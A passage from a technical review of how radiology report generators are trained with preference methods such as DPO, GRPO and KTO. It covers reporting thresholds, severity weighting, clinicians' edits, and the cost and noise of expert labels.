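A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the advantages become ±2.5 for the pneumothorax and ±0.5 for the fracture, in proportion to the weights. *EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR. Applied after SFT, standard GRPO averaged 0.423 over seven automatic metrics, below the 0.440 of SFT alone. Dr. GRPO averaged 0.458 (the paper prints 0.453, but its seven scores average 0.458). The reward was a sum of automatic metrics with no severity grades, so the gain did not come from severity weighting, but it suggests that developers can drop the division without hurting the model. Without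 the division, though, a few complicated patients whose reports differ by many errors could dominate the updates.

### The reporting threshold

Weights also determine how sure a generator should be before it mentions a finding. Let $p$ be the probability, given the image, that the patient has a pneumothorax. Let $w_{\text{false}}$ be the penalty for reporting one that isn't there and $w_{\text{missed}}$ the penalty for leaving out one that is. Mentioning it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,w_{\text{false}}$, and leaving it out has an expected cost of $p\,w_{\text{missed}}$. Mentioning is cheaper when $p\,w_{\text{missed}} > (1-p)\,w_{\text{false}}$, which rearranges to

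$$p > \frac{w_{\text{false}}}{w_{\text{false}} + w_{\text{missed}}}.$$

With equal weights, the threshold is 0.5. A generator that assigns a pneumothorax a 40% probability then gets a higher average reward by not mentioning it. This may do little harm for a common finding, but it is a bad policy for a rare and dangerous one, because a rare finding needs very strong evidence to become more likely than not. If 1% of patients have a pneumothorax, an image reaches the threshold only if its appearance is at least 99 times as probable with a pneumothorax as without one, so faint or partly hidden cases would go unreported.

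If a missed finding weighs four times as much as a false one, the threshold drops to 0.2, and the image need only be about 25 times as probable with a pneumothorax as without one. The generator will report more of the faint cases, but four out of five mentions just above the threshold will be false alarms. That may be acceptable for a pneumothorax, which a clinician can check with a second look, but it makes little sense for an old rib fracture. The ratio of the weights should therefore vary by finding, and using a single pair for every finding is a crude compromise.

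Severity grades can unintentionally shift the threshold. Corbière and colleagues report that, in the CT reports with planted errors, radiologists graded 71% of the false findings insignificant. With weights of 5 for significant errors and 1 for insignificant ones, the average penalty for a false finding would be $0.29 \times 5 + 0.71 \times 1 = 2.16$. If the penalty for a missed finding is 5, the threshold is 0.30. The share of false findings graded insignificant may differ for a real generator.

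The derivation assumes that the generator either states a finding or leaves it out. Real reports also contain hedges ("possible small pneumothorax"), and the best policy then depends on how graders mark them. This matters because errors of certainty made up 14% of everything the radiologists logged on those CT reports. A reward that also gives credit $c$ for each correct finding lowers the threshold further, to $w_{\text{false}} / (w_{\text{false}} + w_{\text{missed}} + c)$.

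Standard GRPO and DPO can both undo the chosen threshold for mentioning a finding. Take a set of images that look alike to the generator, a share $p$ of which show a pneumothorax, and suppose half the reports in each group mention it and the reports are otherwise the same. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a mention has an advantage of 1 when the pneumothorax is there and −1 when it isn't. The average advantage of a mention is $2p - 1$, which is positive only above $p = 0.5$, whatever the error weights. DPO has the same threshold if the reports in each pair differ only in the mention, because the report with the mention is chosen in a share $p$ of the pairs and rejected in the rest. A developer could therefore weight missed findings four times as heavily as false ones and still train a generator that doesn't mention a pneumothorax when its probability is 40%. Leaving out the division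 in GRPO restores the threshold of 0.2, as does multiplying each pair's loss in DPO by the gap between the two rewards.

Developers don't have to fix the weights before training. In *Radiology Report Generation via Multi-objective Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a generator that takes the weights as an input alongside the image. During training, they drew random weights $p_1, \dots, p_m$ that add up to 1 and rewarded each report $y$ with $\sum_i p_i r_i(y)$, where each $r_i$ is a different measure of quality. A user can then choose the weights for each report without retraining the model.

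The rewards on MIMIC-CXR were BLEU on single words (BLEU-1) and CheXbert F1. Despite the paper's title, no radiologist's preference went into the rewards. Moving all the weight from BLEU-1 to F1 raised F1 from 0.316 to 0.353 and lowered BLEU-1 from 0.416 to 0.392, so the weights had a modest effect on the model. The paper's text gives the F1 gain as 0.363 to 0.436, but those are the precision figures. The best language scores and the best clinical scores that Xiao and colleagues compare with earlier systems come from opposite weight settings, so no single set of reports achieved both. With counts of false and missed findings as the two rewards, the same design might let a hospital set its own reporting threshold, but Xiao and colleagues did not try this.

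*Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) also builds preference data for several objectives from automatic metrics and acknowledges that these may not match what clinicians need.

### Yes/no labels for KTO

A yes/no label such as "no significant error" shows whether a report is acceptable, which a preference doesn't, and it needs only one report per image. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a loss for such labels, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, with a shape borrowed from the two psychologists' account of how people value gains and losses. Write $r_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for the log-ratio that also appears in DPO. The loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where

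$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if the report is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if it is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

and $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$ to match. The baseline $z_0$ estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the starting model. A desirable report lowers the loss only if its probability rises by more than this baseline, so the policy gains little from indiscriminate changes.

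Report B is desirable under the label "no significant error", and report A is undesirable. Either report could have been used without the other. The log-ratios from the DPO example are 2 for B and −3 for A. With $z_0 = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and both $\lambda$ values at 1, B contributes $1 - \sigma(0.1) \approx 0.48$ to the loss and A contributes $1 - \sigma(0.4) \approx 0.40$, both down from 0.5 at the start of training.

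The label discards a lot of information. It ignores B's three insignificant errors, and a report with six significant errors gets the same label as A. As a partial remedy for graded feedback, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting the label by a threshold on the score and giving more weight to examples with extreme scores.

A developer also has to account for unequal numbers of good and bad reports. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ lies between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023), radiologists found at least one clinically significant error in 19.9% of the chest X-ray reports generated by Flamingo-CXR. That is about four desirable reports for every undesirable one, so with $\lambda_D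 = 1$ the rule gives a $\lambda_U$ between 2.7 and 4. However, the rule comes from general benchmarks, where producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic text, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest weighting undesirable examples more heavily than the rule allows. Radiology seems closer to that case, which would put $\lambda_U$ above 4.

KTO matched or beat DPO on general text for models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. It also beat DPO on a dataset cut to one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. This suits radiology, where a radiologist would normally check one draft per patient. Hein and colleagues included KTO in their chest X-ray experiments, but used automated scores instead of radiologists' labels. KTO took 2.2 times as long to train as DPO in those experiments.

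The evidence on noisy labels is more mixed. KTO's updates shrink towards zero when the policy strongly contradicts an example's label. This protects the policy from some wrong labels, which is useful because radiologists often disagree about significance. But it could also prevent the policy from learning difficult examples that are correctly labelled, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge. A correct report of a rare finding might be one such example if training on many normal reports has lowered its probability.

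### Corrected reports as chosen examples

A radiologist's correction directly provides a preference pair, with the corrected report as chosen and the original as rejected. For report A, the correction replaces "There is no pneumothorax" with "There is a small right apical pneumothorax", so the two reports differ only in that sentence. Unlike the pair of B and A, this pair doesn't also reward a false rib fracture.

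Before using such pairs, a developer should undo any edits that only change the style, and any that add information the generator couldn't have had, such as growth since an earlier scan. A report that needed no edits gives no pair, but it can serve as a desirable example for KTO. Getting 1,000 pairs with a significant correction takes about 5,000 graded reports if a fifth of reports have a significant error, as with Flamingo-CXR.

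Severity has to be handled separately, because at the start of training DPO gives the same loss to the correction of report A as to the correction of report B, which removes three insignificant errors. The developer can apply only the edits that correct significant errors, or multiply each pair's loss by the total weight of the errors removed (5 for A and 3 for B).

EditGRPO brings corrections into reinforcement learning, with edits from a program and not from a radiologist. For each study the policy writes five reports, and the program adds an edited copy of each to make a group of ten. A model trained to extract medical entities compares each report with the reference, and the program applies the first of these rules that fits:

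- If a sentence contradicts the reference about whether a finding is present, replace it with the reference sentence.
- If a sentence contains a false finding, replace it with the most similar reference sentence, or delete it if none is similar enough.
- If the report lacks a finding, append the reference sentence that contains it.

In the invented case, the contradiction rule would fix report A. The edits are most useful when all five reports deny the pneumothorax, because the model would then learn nothing about it from ordinary GRPO. An edited copy adds one report that gets it right. Having every report miss a finding is a real risk on chest X-rays, where most studies are normal. When Zhang and colleagues ran GRPO on a general-purpose model without SFT, the model often defaulted to generic "no finding" reports and its average score was only 0.174.

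After SFT, EditGRPO averaged 0.472 across seven metrics on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.440 for SFT alone and 0.458 for Dr. GRPO without edits, so the edits account for a little under half of the gain over SFT. Three of the metrics were closely related to the reward (RadGraph F1, CheXbert micro-F1 over 14 labels and RaTEScore), but GREEN, which was not in the reward, also rose from 0.358 to 0.383. Across four chest X-ray datasets, the average gain over SFT was 3.4 points.

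Zhang and colleagues also claim an average gain of 5.9 points on two datasets that the model had not trained on, but this figure is less reliable. For one of these datasets, PadChest-GR, six of the seven scores for the SFT baseline are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for a model that was trained on PadChest-GR, which looks like a copying error. The 3.2-point gain on the other dataset, IU-Xray, does not have this problem.

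Replacing whole reports instead of sentences reduced the MIMIC-CXR average to 0.438, slightly below SFT. This supports asking radiologists to change as little as possible, though the result comes from one model with three billion parameters. No radiologist rated the output, and the editing rules don't account for severity, so a false rib fracture would be fixed the same way as a false pneumothorax.

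### Penalties on the marked words

If a radiologist marks where an error is, training can penalise those words and leave the rest of the report alone. In GRPO, this means giving each token its own advantage instead of a shared one. The advantage is negative for the marked tokens, in proportion to the error's weight, and zero or slightly positive for the others. In report A, only the sentence that denies the pneumothorax would lose probability.

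Liu, Li and colleagues, in *SAT-RRG*, a 2026 conference paper, built a loss of this kind with a language model as the referee. The referee is a frozen copy of the generator's own language model. It compares the generated report with the reference and puts tags around the words that conflict. The loss, slightly simplified, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{\lambda}{E}\sum_{t \in \text{error}} w_t \log p_t \;-\; \frac{1}{C}\sum_{t \in \text{correct}} w_t \log p_t\right).$$

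Here $p_t$ is the probability of the generator's most likely token at position $t$, and $E$ and $C$ are the numbers of tagged and untagged tokens. The weight $w_t$ depends on how confident the generator is. Minimising the first sum lowers the probability of the tagged tokens, and minimising the second raises the probability of the untagged ones.

Liu and colleagues give an example in which the false phrase "consolidation is present" comes before a correct "no pleural effusion". One update lowers the probability of "consolidation" from 0.80 to 0.55 and raises that of "no" from 0.92 to 0.96. These numbers are illustrative, not measured. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't single out wrong words in this way.

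This precision depends on correct tags. In one example from the referee's prompt, a generated report falsely describes a focal consolidation. The prompt's model answer tags "is noted" but not "Focal consolidation", so the loss would reinforce the false finding. Liu and colleagues say the method is robust to imperfect tags, and report gains in both language and clinical metrics on MIMIC-CXR and IU-Xray. The results were less even across the 14 disease categories. BLEU-1 rose in 13, while RadGraph F1 rose in nine, stayed level in three and fell slightly in two (support devices and enlarged cardiomediastinum).

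*LLM-RG4* also locates important words automatically, but it looks for them in the reference report. It traces which words led CheXbert to assign a positive or uncertain label, then raises the SFT loss for the whole sentence containing them. This puts more emphasis on correct sentences but does not penalise incorrect ones.

The tags in *SAT-RRG* carry no severity grade, so a false rib fracture and a false pneumothorax receive the same penalty if the generator is equally confident of both. The prompts in *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) could supply these grades for chest X-rays. A language model first lists each span that differs from the reference, then judges in a second pass whether the error is significant. Radiologists can supply the same information. On Corbière and colleagues' CT reports, they attached 94.5% of the errors they logged to a line of the report, each with a grade for significance.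 A line is a coarser target than a phrase, so the penalty would also fall on any correct words in the line.

Omissions are harder to penalise in this way. Report A contains the words "no pneumothorax", which a grader can mark. If it had left out the pneumothorax entirely, there would be no words to penalise, and *SAT-RRG* would have to rely on the SFT term to teach the missing sentence. A corrected report is the better training example for such omissions, because it contains the sentence the radiologist inserted, which tags can't supply.

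## Training directly on clinicians' judgements: what has been tried

*Direct Clinician Preference Optimization* is perhaps the clearest case of training a radiology model on clinicians' judgements. In this student project for a Stanford course in 2024, Dalmaz, Reinhart and Timmerman fine-tuned a language model to write the impression of a radiology report from its findings. The model does not use images, and the work has not been peer reviewed. Other developers have trained models on clinicians' edits to medical notes or, outside medicine, on people's corrections of image descriptions.

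### Reader scores as preference pairs

The students reused labels from a reader study by Van Veen and colleagues and collected no new ones. In that study, five clinicians compared a model's summary of a report with an expert's, scoring each comparison on completeness, correctness and conciseness. Positive scores favoured the model's summary and negative scores the expert's. The students added up the 15 scores for each comparison, and the summary favoured by the total became the chosen one in a DPO pair.

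In their example, the radiologist found no bleeding inside the skull. The model's summary of the report begins "No acute intracranial hemorrhage", while the expert's begins "stable size of ventricles".

| Reader | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
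| All | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |

The total is 11, so the model's summary is chosen, and the result does not show that the third reader disagreed. The sum also gives conciseness as much weight as correctness. If all five readers scored a summary +1 for completeness, +1 for conciseness and −1 for correctness, it would total +5 and be chosen, although every reader thought it less correct than the alternative. A developer who wanted fewer errors could have used the correctness scores alone.

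Every pair also compares a machine-written summary with a human-written one. So, as with RadPref, a model could learn to recognise the source that readers tended to favour rather than what made its summaries better.

The students started from FLAN-T5-XL, a general-purpose language model. They ran SFT on the training part of Open-i, a public set of about 3,400 chest X-ray reports with impressions, and then DPO for 500 steps with four pairs per step. That is 2,000 pairs, counting repeats, but they don't state how many were distinct. The DPO stage took about two minutes.

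On the Open-i test set, ROUGE-L (a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share) rose from 64.6 to 65.5. This is a small gain, and the students give no confidence interval for it. When they replaced the DPO loss with KTO, ROUGE-L was 64.6, the same as with no preference training.

ROUGE-L is also a poor test of whether the training worked. It rewards summaries that follow the expert's wording, even though in pairs like the one above the clinicians had preferred the other summary to the expert's. Dalmaz and colleagues used other automated metrics too, including CheXbert and RadGraph scores, but no clinician rated the new model's summaries. They recommend a clinician-led reader study.

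The students' two sample cases are also inconclusive. In one, the findings describe patchy opacities in the right upper lung, and the expert's impression is right upper lobe pneumonia. The DPO model's summary opens with "Left basilar opacities, possibly related to atelectasis" (partial collapse of the lung), then copies the right-sided opacities from the findings without mentioning pneumonia. The students acknowledge that the model put the disease on the wrong side but still rate this summary slightly above the SFT model's because it attempts a diagnosis. That seems generous, since the diagnosis is wrong and the left-sided finding is invented. In the other case, the DPO model suggests atelectasis as the cause of a left-sided opacity that the SFT model only called "stable". This is more useful, but the DPO model omits infection, which the expert also listed as a possible cause.

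### Learning from edits to clinical notes

Clinicians already correct the AI drafts they use at work, so their edits could supply training data without separate labelling. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, tried this at Abridge, a company whose software drafts clinical notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. Doctors and scribes had edited 215 of these drafts, from 10 physicians, without instructions on how to edit. The training set was 70 notes, which gave 1,279 examples. Each example contained a stretch of conversation, the AI's summary of it and the edited summary.

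Their method, sequence alignment (un)likelihood training (SALT), starts by lining up the draft with the edited version word by word. Suppose the draft says "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the clinician changes this to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The words "patient" and "aspirin" are kept, "takes", "one" and "daily" are deleted, and "doesn't want to take" is added. Slightly simplified, the loss is

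$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w_{\text{del}}\sum_{t \in \text{deleted}} \log(1-p_t) \;-\; w_{\text{keep}}\sum_{t \in \text{kept}} \log p_t \;-\; w_{\text{add}}\sum_{t \in \text{added}} \log p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to word $t$. (This follows the description in the paper. The printed formula would penalise the added words too, presumably by mistake.)

If the generator gives "no" a probability of 0.8 at the start of "no pneumothorax" and a radiologist deletes that word, the word's term in the loss is $-\ln(1-0.8) \approx 1.6$. The term falls to about 0.1 once the probability is down to 0.1. SALT can also handle omissions, because the sum over added words includes any sentence the radiologist inserts. But like SFT, it doesn't distinguish a swapped synonym from a clinical error.

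Yao and colleagues report that SALT improved the summaries of two sizes of T5, an older and fairly small language model, and that it worked better than DPO on the same kind of data. There is little evidence that clinicians would agree. For privacy reasons, nobody rated the summaries for the notes with real edits. Two medical students rated summaries from a different dataset. The researchers had no edits for that dataset, so they used "imitation edits", which treat an existing human-written summary as though its author had produced it by editing the AI's draft.

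Radiology has hundreds of thousands of reference reports that could serve as imitation edits. But a radiologist who never saw the draft will word most sentences differently, so aligning the report with the draft would mark many correct phrases as deleted. Real edits are more useful because they leave correct sentences unchanged.

Real edits have a different problem because clinicians know things the model doesn't. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), also with researchers at Abridge, analysed 30,000 encounters in which clinicians had edited AI-drafted notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one "ungrounded" edit, a change to the clinical content that the model's input doesn't support. The clinician may have seen a new lab result or spoken to a colleague. These edits are often correct, but a model trained to reproduce them learns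 to write plausible details it has no evidence for.

To test this, Jeong and colleagues needed data they could publish, so they simulated the edits. Three language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters drafted discharge summaries for patients in MIMIC-III, a public set of intensive care records. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the clinician's summary for that patient. Nurse practitioners checked 25 of these edits and judged them all reasonable.

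Fine-tuning on the raw edited summaries brought the models closer to the clinicians' summaries but also increased the amount of unsupported content. The researchers then split each revision into single edits, reversed those that were unsupported or reflected personal style, and trained on what was left. This kept much of the improvement while adding little unsupported content. A language model made the edits, so the size of the effect may differ with real clinicians' edits, but the mechanism should apply to radiology. For example, a radiologist who finds a pneumothorax may add that the ward has been told by telephone, and a generator trained on enough such edits would start to report calls that were never made.

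### Radiologists' corrections and the trouble with plain DPO

Teaching hospitals already produce edits of this kind, because a senior radiologist (the attending) routinely revises preliminary reports before they become final. *RADAR* (2026) collected such revisions for CT scans. GPT-4o listed the differences between the preliminary and final reports, and an attending radiologist removed wrong entries and added missed ones. A radiologist with ten years' experience then graded each edit as critical, moderate or negligible, given the reason for the scan. The dataset leaves out edits that mention earlier scans, one of the most common kinds of ungrounded edit, because nobody could verify them from a single CT.

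This is close to what direct training would need, but *RADAR* is a benchmark for testing models that review reports. Its natural edits are also corrections to human drafts, and a generator may make different mistakes. In *A multitask framework for automated interpretation of multi-frame right upper quadrant ultrasound* (2026), a radiologist corrected AI-written ultrasound reports, and six other radiologists compared them with human-written ones to find out whether the corrected reports could pass as human.

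The best evidence that such corrections would be worth training on comes from outside medicine. For *RLHF-V* (2023), people corrected the false parts of image descriptions written by a vision-language model, and the researchers trained on the corrections. The model learned more efficiently from them than from 2,200 human judgements, taken from another project, that ranked whole descriptions. The result supports asking radiologists what is wrong with a report as well as which report is better, but it doesn't show that the corrections would justify the expert time they take in radiology. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a review that covers the method, notes that corrections of fragments cost more than preferences between whole responses and are harder to collect at scale.

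*RLHF-V* also reports that plain DPO made poor use of the corrections and that a weighted variant did better. Together with SALT's reported advantage over DPO, this suggests that pairing a corrected report with its original may suit DPO poorly, even though the pair isolates the error well.

*RRG-DPO*, by Liu, Wei and colleagues, gives one possible reason, citing an analysis by Pal and colleagues. When two texts differ by only a few words, DPO can raise the probability of the words that differ while lowering the probability of those that follow, so the chosen text as a whole becomes less likely. The loss doesn't prevent this. In the earlier example, log-ratios of 2 for the chosen report and −3 for the rejected one gave a loss of 0.47. Log-ratios of −2 and −7 give the same loss, even though the policy has become less likely to write either report.

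Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-positive, adds a penalty whenever the chosen report becomes less likely than it was under the starting model:

$$\max\left(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}\right).$$

Before weighting, this penalty is zero in the first case above and 2 in the second. When Liu and colleagues added it to DPO on chest X-ray reports, CheXbert F1 rose only from 0.420 to 0.427. However, their pairs were whole reports from different patients. The penalty might matter more for radiologists' corrections, which change fewer words.

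### Preference training without clinicians' preferences

None of the projects above used errors graded by radiologists to train a generator that writes reports from images. Vahdati and colleagues blame the amount of feedback required. Their report-generation example of reinforcement learning from human feedback is CheXalign, and their example of DPO is a study of invented comparisons. Both relied on automated labels.

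Several such studies use the language of preferences, or mention radiologists' preferences, without asking a radiologist to choose between reports. In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) aimed to stop a chest X-ray generator from referring to earlier scans it had not been given. In *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation*, Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2025) used another patient's report as the rejected example. RRG-DPO does this too, but searches for a report that is similar but wrong. In *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on brief spoken notes, with no images.

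| Study | Chosen report | Rejected report | What selected or made the pair | Pairs | Experts who judged the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | Reference without comparisons | Original reference | GPT-4 | 19,806 | A radiologist or resident, 33 studies |
| Samokhin and colleagues | Reference | Another patient's report | Chance | Drawn afresh during training | One radiologist, 100 cases |
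| Liu and colleagues (RRG-DPO) | Reference | Similar report with conflicting findings | Text similarity and CheXbert | Up to 270,790 X-ray and 24,128 CT | None reported |
| Hao and colleagues | Reference | The model's own faulty report | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,804 | Ultrasound specialists |

The chosen report in each pair is always a reference report or an edited version of one. These pairs therefore train the generator towards much the same text as SFT does, but also give it an example to avoid.

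Banerjee and colleagues came closest to using expert knowledge. Radiologists helped them list words that often signal a comparison, such as "stable", and write examples for the GPT-4 prompt. GPT-4 then labelled every line of each reference report by how far it depended on an earlier scan, and rewrote or deleted the lines that did. Its labels were noisy, and it removed only about 60% of the comparisons.

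DPO on these pairs still cut the average number of lines with a comparison from 1.34 per report to between 0.28 and 0.42, depending on the version. SFT on the same cleaned reports only cut it to 1.28. This is good evidence that training on examples of what to avoid can teach a model something that SFT doesn't. However, SFT gave the best clinical accuracy scores, while the DPO models stayed close to the starting model.

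The three DPO versions gave full, half or no weight to lines unrelated to comparisons. In a blinded reading of 33 studies, the half-weight version had the fewest invented comparisons, but 85% of its reports contained a clinically significant error, against 64% for the starting model, 64% for full weight and 70% for no weight. Choosing a version by invented comparisons alone would therefore have favoured the one with clinically significant errors in the most reports. It is unclear why half weight should do worse than both extremes. The gap between 85% and 64% is only seven reports, so chance may explain part of it, but the half-weight version also had the lowest RadGraph F1 on the full test set.

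In UltraReporter, the physician has already interpreted the images, and the model only has to turn brief notes into a full report. Typical errors come from ambiguous notes, such as one that mentions an enlarged gallbladder, then gallstones, then "size 8.6 x 4.6". A physician knows the measurement belongs to the gallbladder, but the model may attach it to the stones. Gemini scored the model's reports for accuracy and completeness, and those with a low score on either became the rejected examples. Training with DPO on these examples raised accuracy, which GPT-4.1 graded on a five-point scale, from 4.62 to 4.82.

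Specialists considered 84% of the final system's drafts at least as good as the physicians' original reports. But they didn't compare these drafts with drafts from the model before DPO, so their ratings can't show what the preference stage contributed.

The two studies that used other patients' reports as the rejected examples differ on whether a randomly chosen report is good enough. Samokhin and colleagues applied the method to several public chest X-ray generators. RadCliQ scores improved for every generator on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus, but results on the smaller IU X-Ray dataset were mixed. A radiologist with 15 years' experience preferred the new model's report in 33 of 100 cases and the old model's in 7, and rated the other 60 as ties. Samokhin and colleagues do not say whether the radiologist knew which model wrote each report.

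Its sample reports are less impressive. One, offered as an example of greater clinical detail, describes both a large and a "small to moderate" right pleural effusion in the same sentence.

Liu and colleagues found the opposite when they tested random rejected reports as a baseline. CheXbert F1 on MIMIC-CXR fell from 0.380 to 0.359, and all eight of their other metrics got worse. They argue that a random report is too easy to tell apart from the right one. Their own method takes the 20 training reports most similar to the reference and uses the one whose CheXbert labels differ most from the reference's as the rejected report. It also adds a penalty if sentences in the rejected report that don't conflict with the reference become less likely. This method reached an F1 of 0.443 and also improved two CT generators. It used CheXbert both to select the pairs and to compute F1, which biases that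 score in its favour, but RaTEScore also rose, from 0.487 to 0.502.

The two teams used different generators and training settings, so each result could be right for its own setup. But if training on random pairs can sometimes produce reports that a radiologist prefers, a gain after DPO on expert preferences doesn't prove that the preferences caused it. A convincing experiment would train a second model on the same reports with the chosen and rejected labels assigned at random, and ask radiologists to compare the two models' output. Dalmaz and colleagues ran no such control, so even their small gain in ROUGE-L may have little to do with the clinicians' scores.

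## How scarce expert labels are and how far they can be stretched

Developers who train on automated labels usually say they do so because radiologists' time is expensive. Expert labels do cost too much for the largest training runs. They are affordable for smaller runs, but they may include few examples of dangerous errors, come from a single grader, or describe reports unlike those the generator now writes.

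### Supply and demand

ReXVal has 200 graded candidate reports. RadEvalExpert, RadPref and MetricEval-BodyCT add 1,124 more. In RaTE-Eval, which covers nine types of imaging, experts scored about 1,850 reports from 0 to 5. Together, the five datasets contain roughly 3,200 graded reports.

Hein and colleagues sampled 320,000 reports for their first DPO run, a hundred times the number in those five datasets. Gundersen and colleagues sampled 1,228,800 for their GRPO run.

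Published proofreading times give a rough idea of how much time expert labeling takes. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues in which the fastest human reader took 25.1 seconds per report, at a cost of $0.42. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a human reading time of 109 seconds for emergency reports from Chinese hospitals.

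| Reports to grade once | Number | Hours at 25.1 seconds | Hours at 109 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal | 200 | 1.4 | 6 |
| DPO run | 320,000 | 2,200 | 9,700 |
| GRPO run | 1,228,800 | 8,600 | 37,200 |

These are probably underestimates, because a proofreader reads one text, while a grader compares it with a reference report or an image and records each error. Even at 109 seconds per report, grading the GRPO run would take one radiologist about 20 years, assuming 1,800 working hours a year. At the fastest reader's price, it would cost about $516,000. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) reports that its automated judge costs 2.3 to 2.6 cents per hundred report pairs, excluding some processing on a local machine. At that price, the same job would cost about $300.

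The GRPO run would also have to stop for grading at each of its 300 steps. Each step produces 4,096 reports, which would take 124 hours to read at 109 seconds per report. To finish grading each step in an hour, a developer would need 124 radiologists.

Both runs were this large because automated grades cost almost nothing, so their size overstates how much grading a developer would need from radiologists. Hao and colleagues trained their ultrasound model on only 1,804 preference pairs. One radiologist could grade both reports in that many pairs in about 109 hours, or under three weeks of work, which a hospital could spare for DPO.

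### Rare errors, single graders and stale labels

A set of labels can be large enough overall and still contain almost no examples of the errors that matter most. Suppose one in 500 generated reports wrongly rules out a visible pneumothorax. A random set of 200 reports has a 67% chance of containing no such error. Collecting 50 examples would require grading about 25,000 reports, which would take about 760 hours.

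Error labels take longer to collect as generators improve, because each report contains fewer errors. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, radiologists found 0.09 clinically significant errors per generated report among the abnormal cases of one dataset, IND1. At that rate, a radiologist spends about 20 minutes reading 11 reports to find one significant error of any kind.

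Scorers are also hard to test on rare errors. In Corbière and colleagues' CT dataset, 57% of the errors that radiologists logged were false findings and only 9% were omissions. The best scorer's correlation with the radiologists' count of false findings was 0.63. No scorer's correlation exceeded 0.22 for any other category, although the comparison used each scorer's overall score, not a separate count for each category.

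Few reports have more than one grader. For *ReXamine-Global* (2024), an internal medicine attending and a radiology resident each graded 120 reports that the other did not see. Both also graded the same 10 reports to check agreement. Splitting reports between graders, as Huang and colleagues' dataset also does, covers more reports for the same money, but a developer can't tell whether a low grade reflects a bad report or a strict grader.

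Labels can also become outdated, because they describe the reports of one model at one time. Suppose a generator usually denies pneumothoraces that are present, and training on radiologists' preferences teaches it to mention them. It may now put some of them on the wrong side. If none of the old preference pairs compares left with right, they can't correct this mistake. A reward model fitted to those pairs will still score the new reports, but with little to base the score on. Reports can change drastically during training. When Gundersen and colleagues used RadGraph F1 alone as the reward, the policy began to write very short reports, which graders of the original model would rarely have seen.

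The public datasets are already stale for a new generator because they contain none of its candidate reports. The GREEN scorer's agreement with radiologists is 0.63 on ReXVal, where radiologists wrote the candidates, and 0.18 on RadEvalExpert, where generators wrote them. However, the first figure covers all errors and the second only significant ones, so the type of candidate may explain only part of the drop.

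The obvious remedy is to keep collecting a few new labels during training. Grading 200 new reports at each of six points in a run would take about 36 hours. These labels would be far too few to supply the reward, but enough to detect when the generator starts making a different kind of mistake.

### How much a few hundred pairs can teach

Suppose every pair of reports has a correct order, meaning the one that most radiologists would choose, and that a single radiologist picks it with probability $q$. Two radiologists who judge independently agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Ignoring ties, Kendall's $\tau$ is then

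$$\tau = q^2 + (1-q)^2 - 2q(1-q) = (2q-1)^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{\tau}}{2}.$$

One radiologist's order is correct 95% of the time at the $\tau$ of 0.81 for total errors on ReXVal, and 82% of the time at the $\tau$ of 0.40 for significant errors on CT.

Suppose a developer wants to learn whether radiologists prefer reports that state the size of an effusion, and that the correct order puts such reports first in 60% of pairs. At $\tau = 0.40$, the labels will put them first in only about 56%, because wrong labels pull the figure towards 50%. With 300 pairs the 95% margin of error is nearly 6 percentage points, so the preference is barely distinguishable from chance. If only one pair in ten contains one report that states the size and one that doesn't, the developer has 30 relevant pairs and a margin of 18 points, which is too wide to show which way the preference goes.

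For small effects like this one, disagreement multiplies the number of pairs needed by about $1/\tau$. At $\tau = 0.40$, 300 pairs are equivalent to about 120 perfectly labelled ones.

For training, grading 300 pairs once is a better use of radiologists' time than grading 100 pairs three times. If three radiologists judge each pair and the majority decides, the label is correct 91% of the time instead of 82%, but the 100 pairs are only about as useful as 68 perfectly labelled ones. Test sets still need several graders so that developers know how noisy the labels are.

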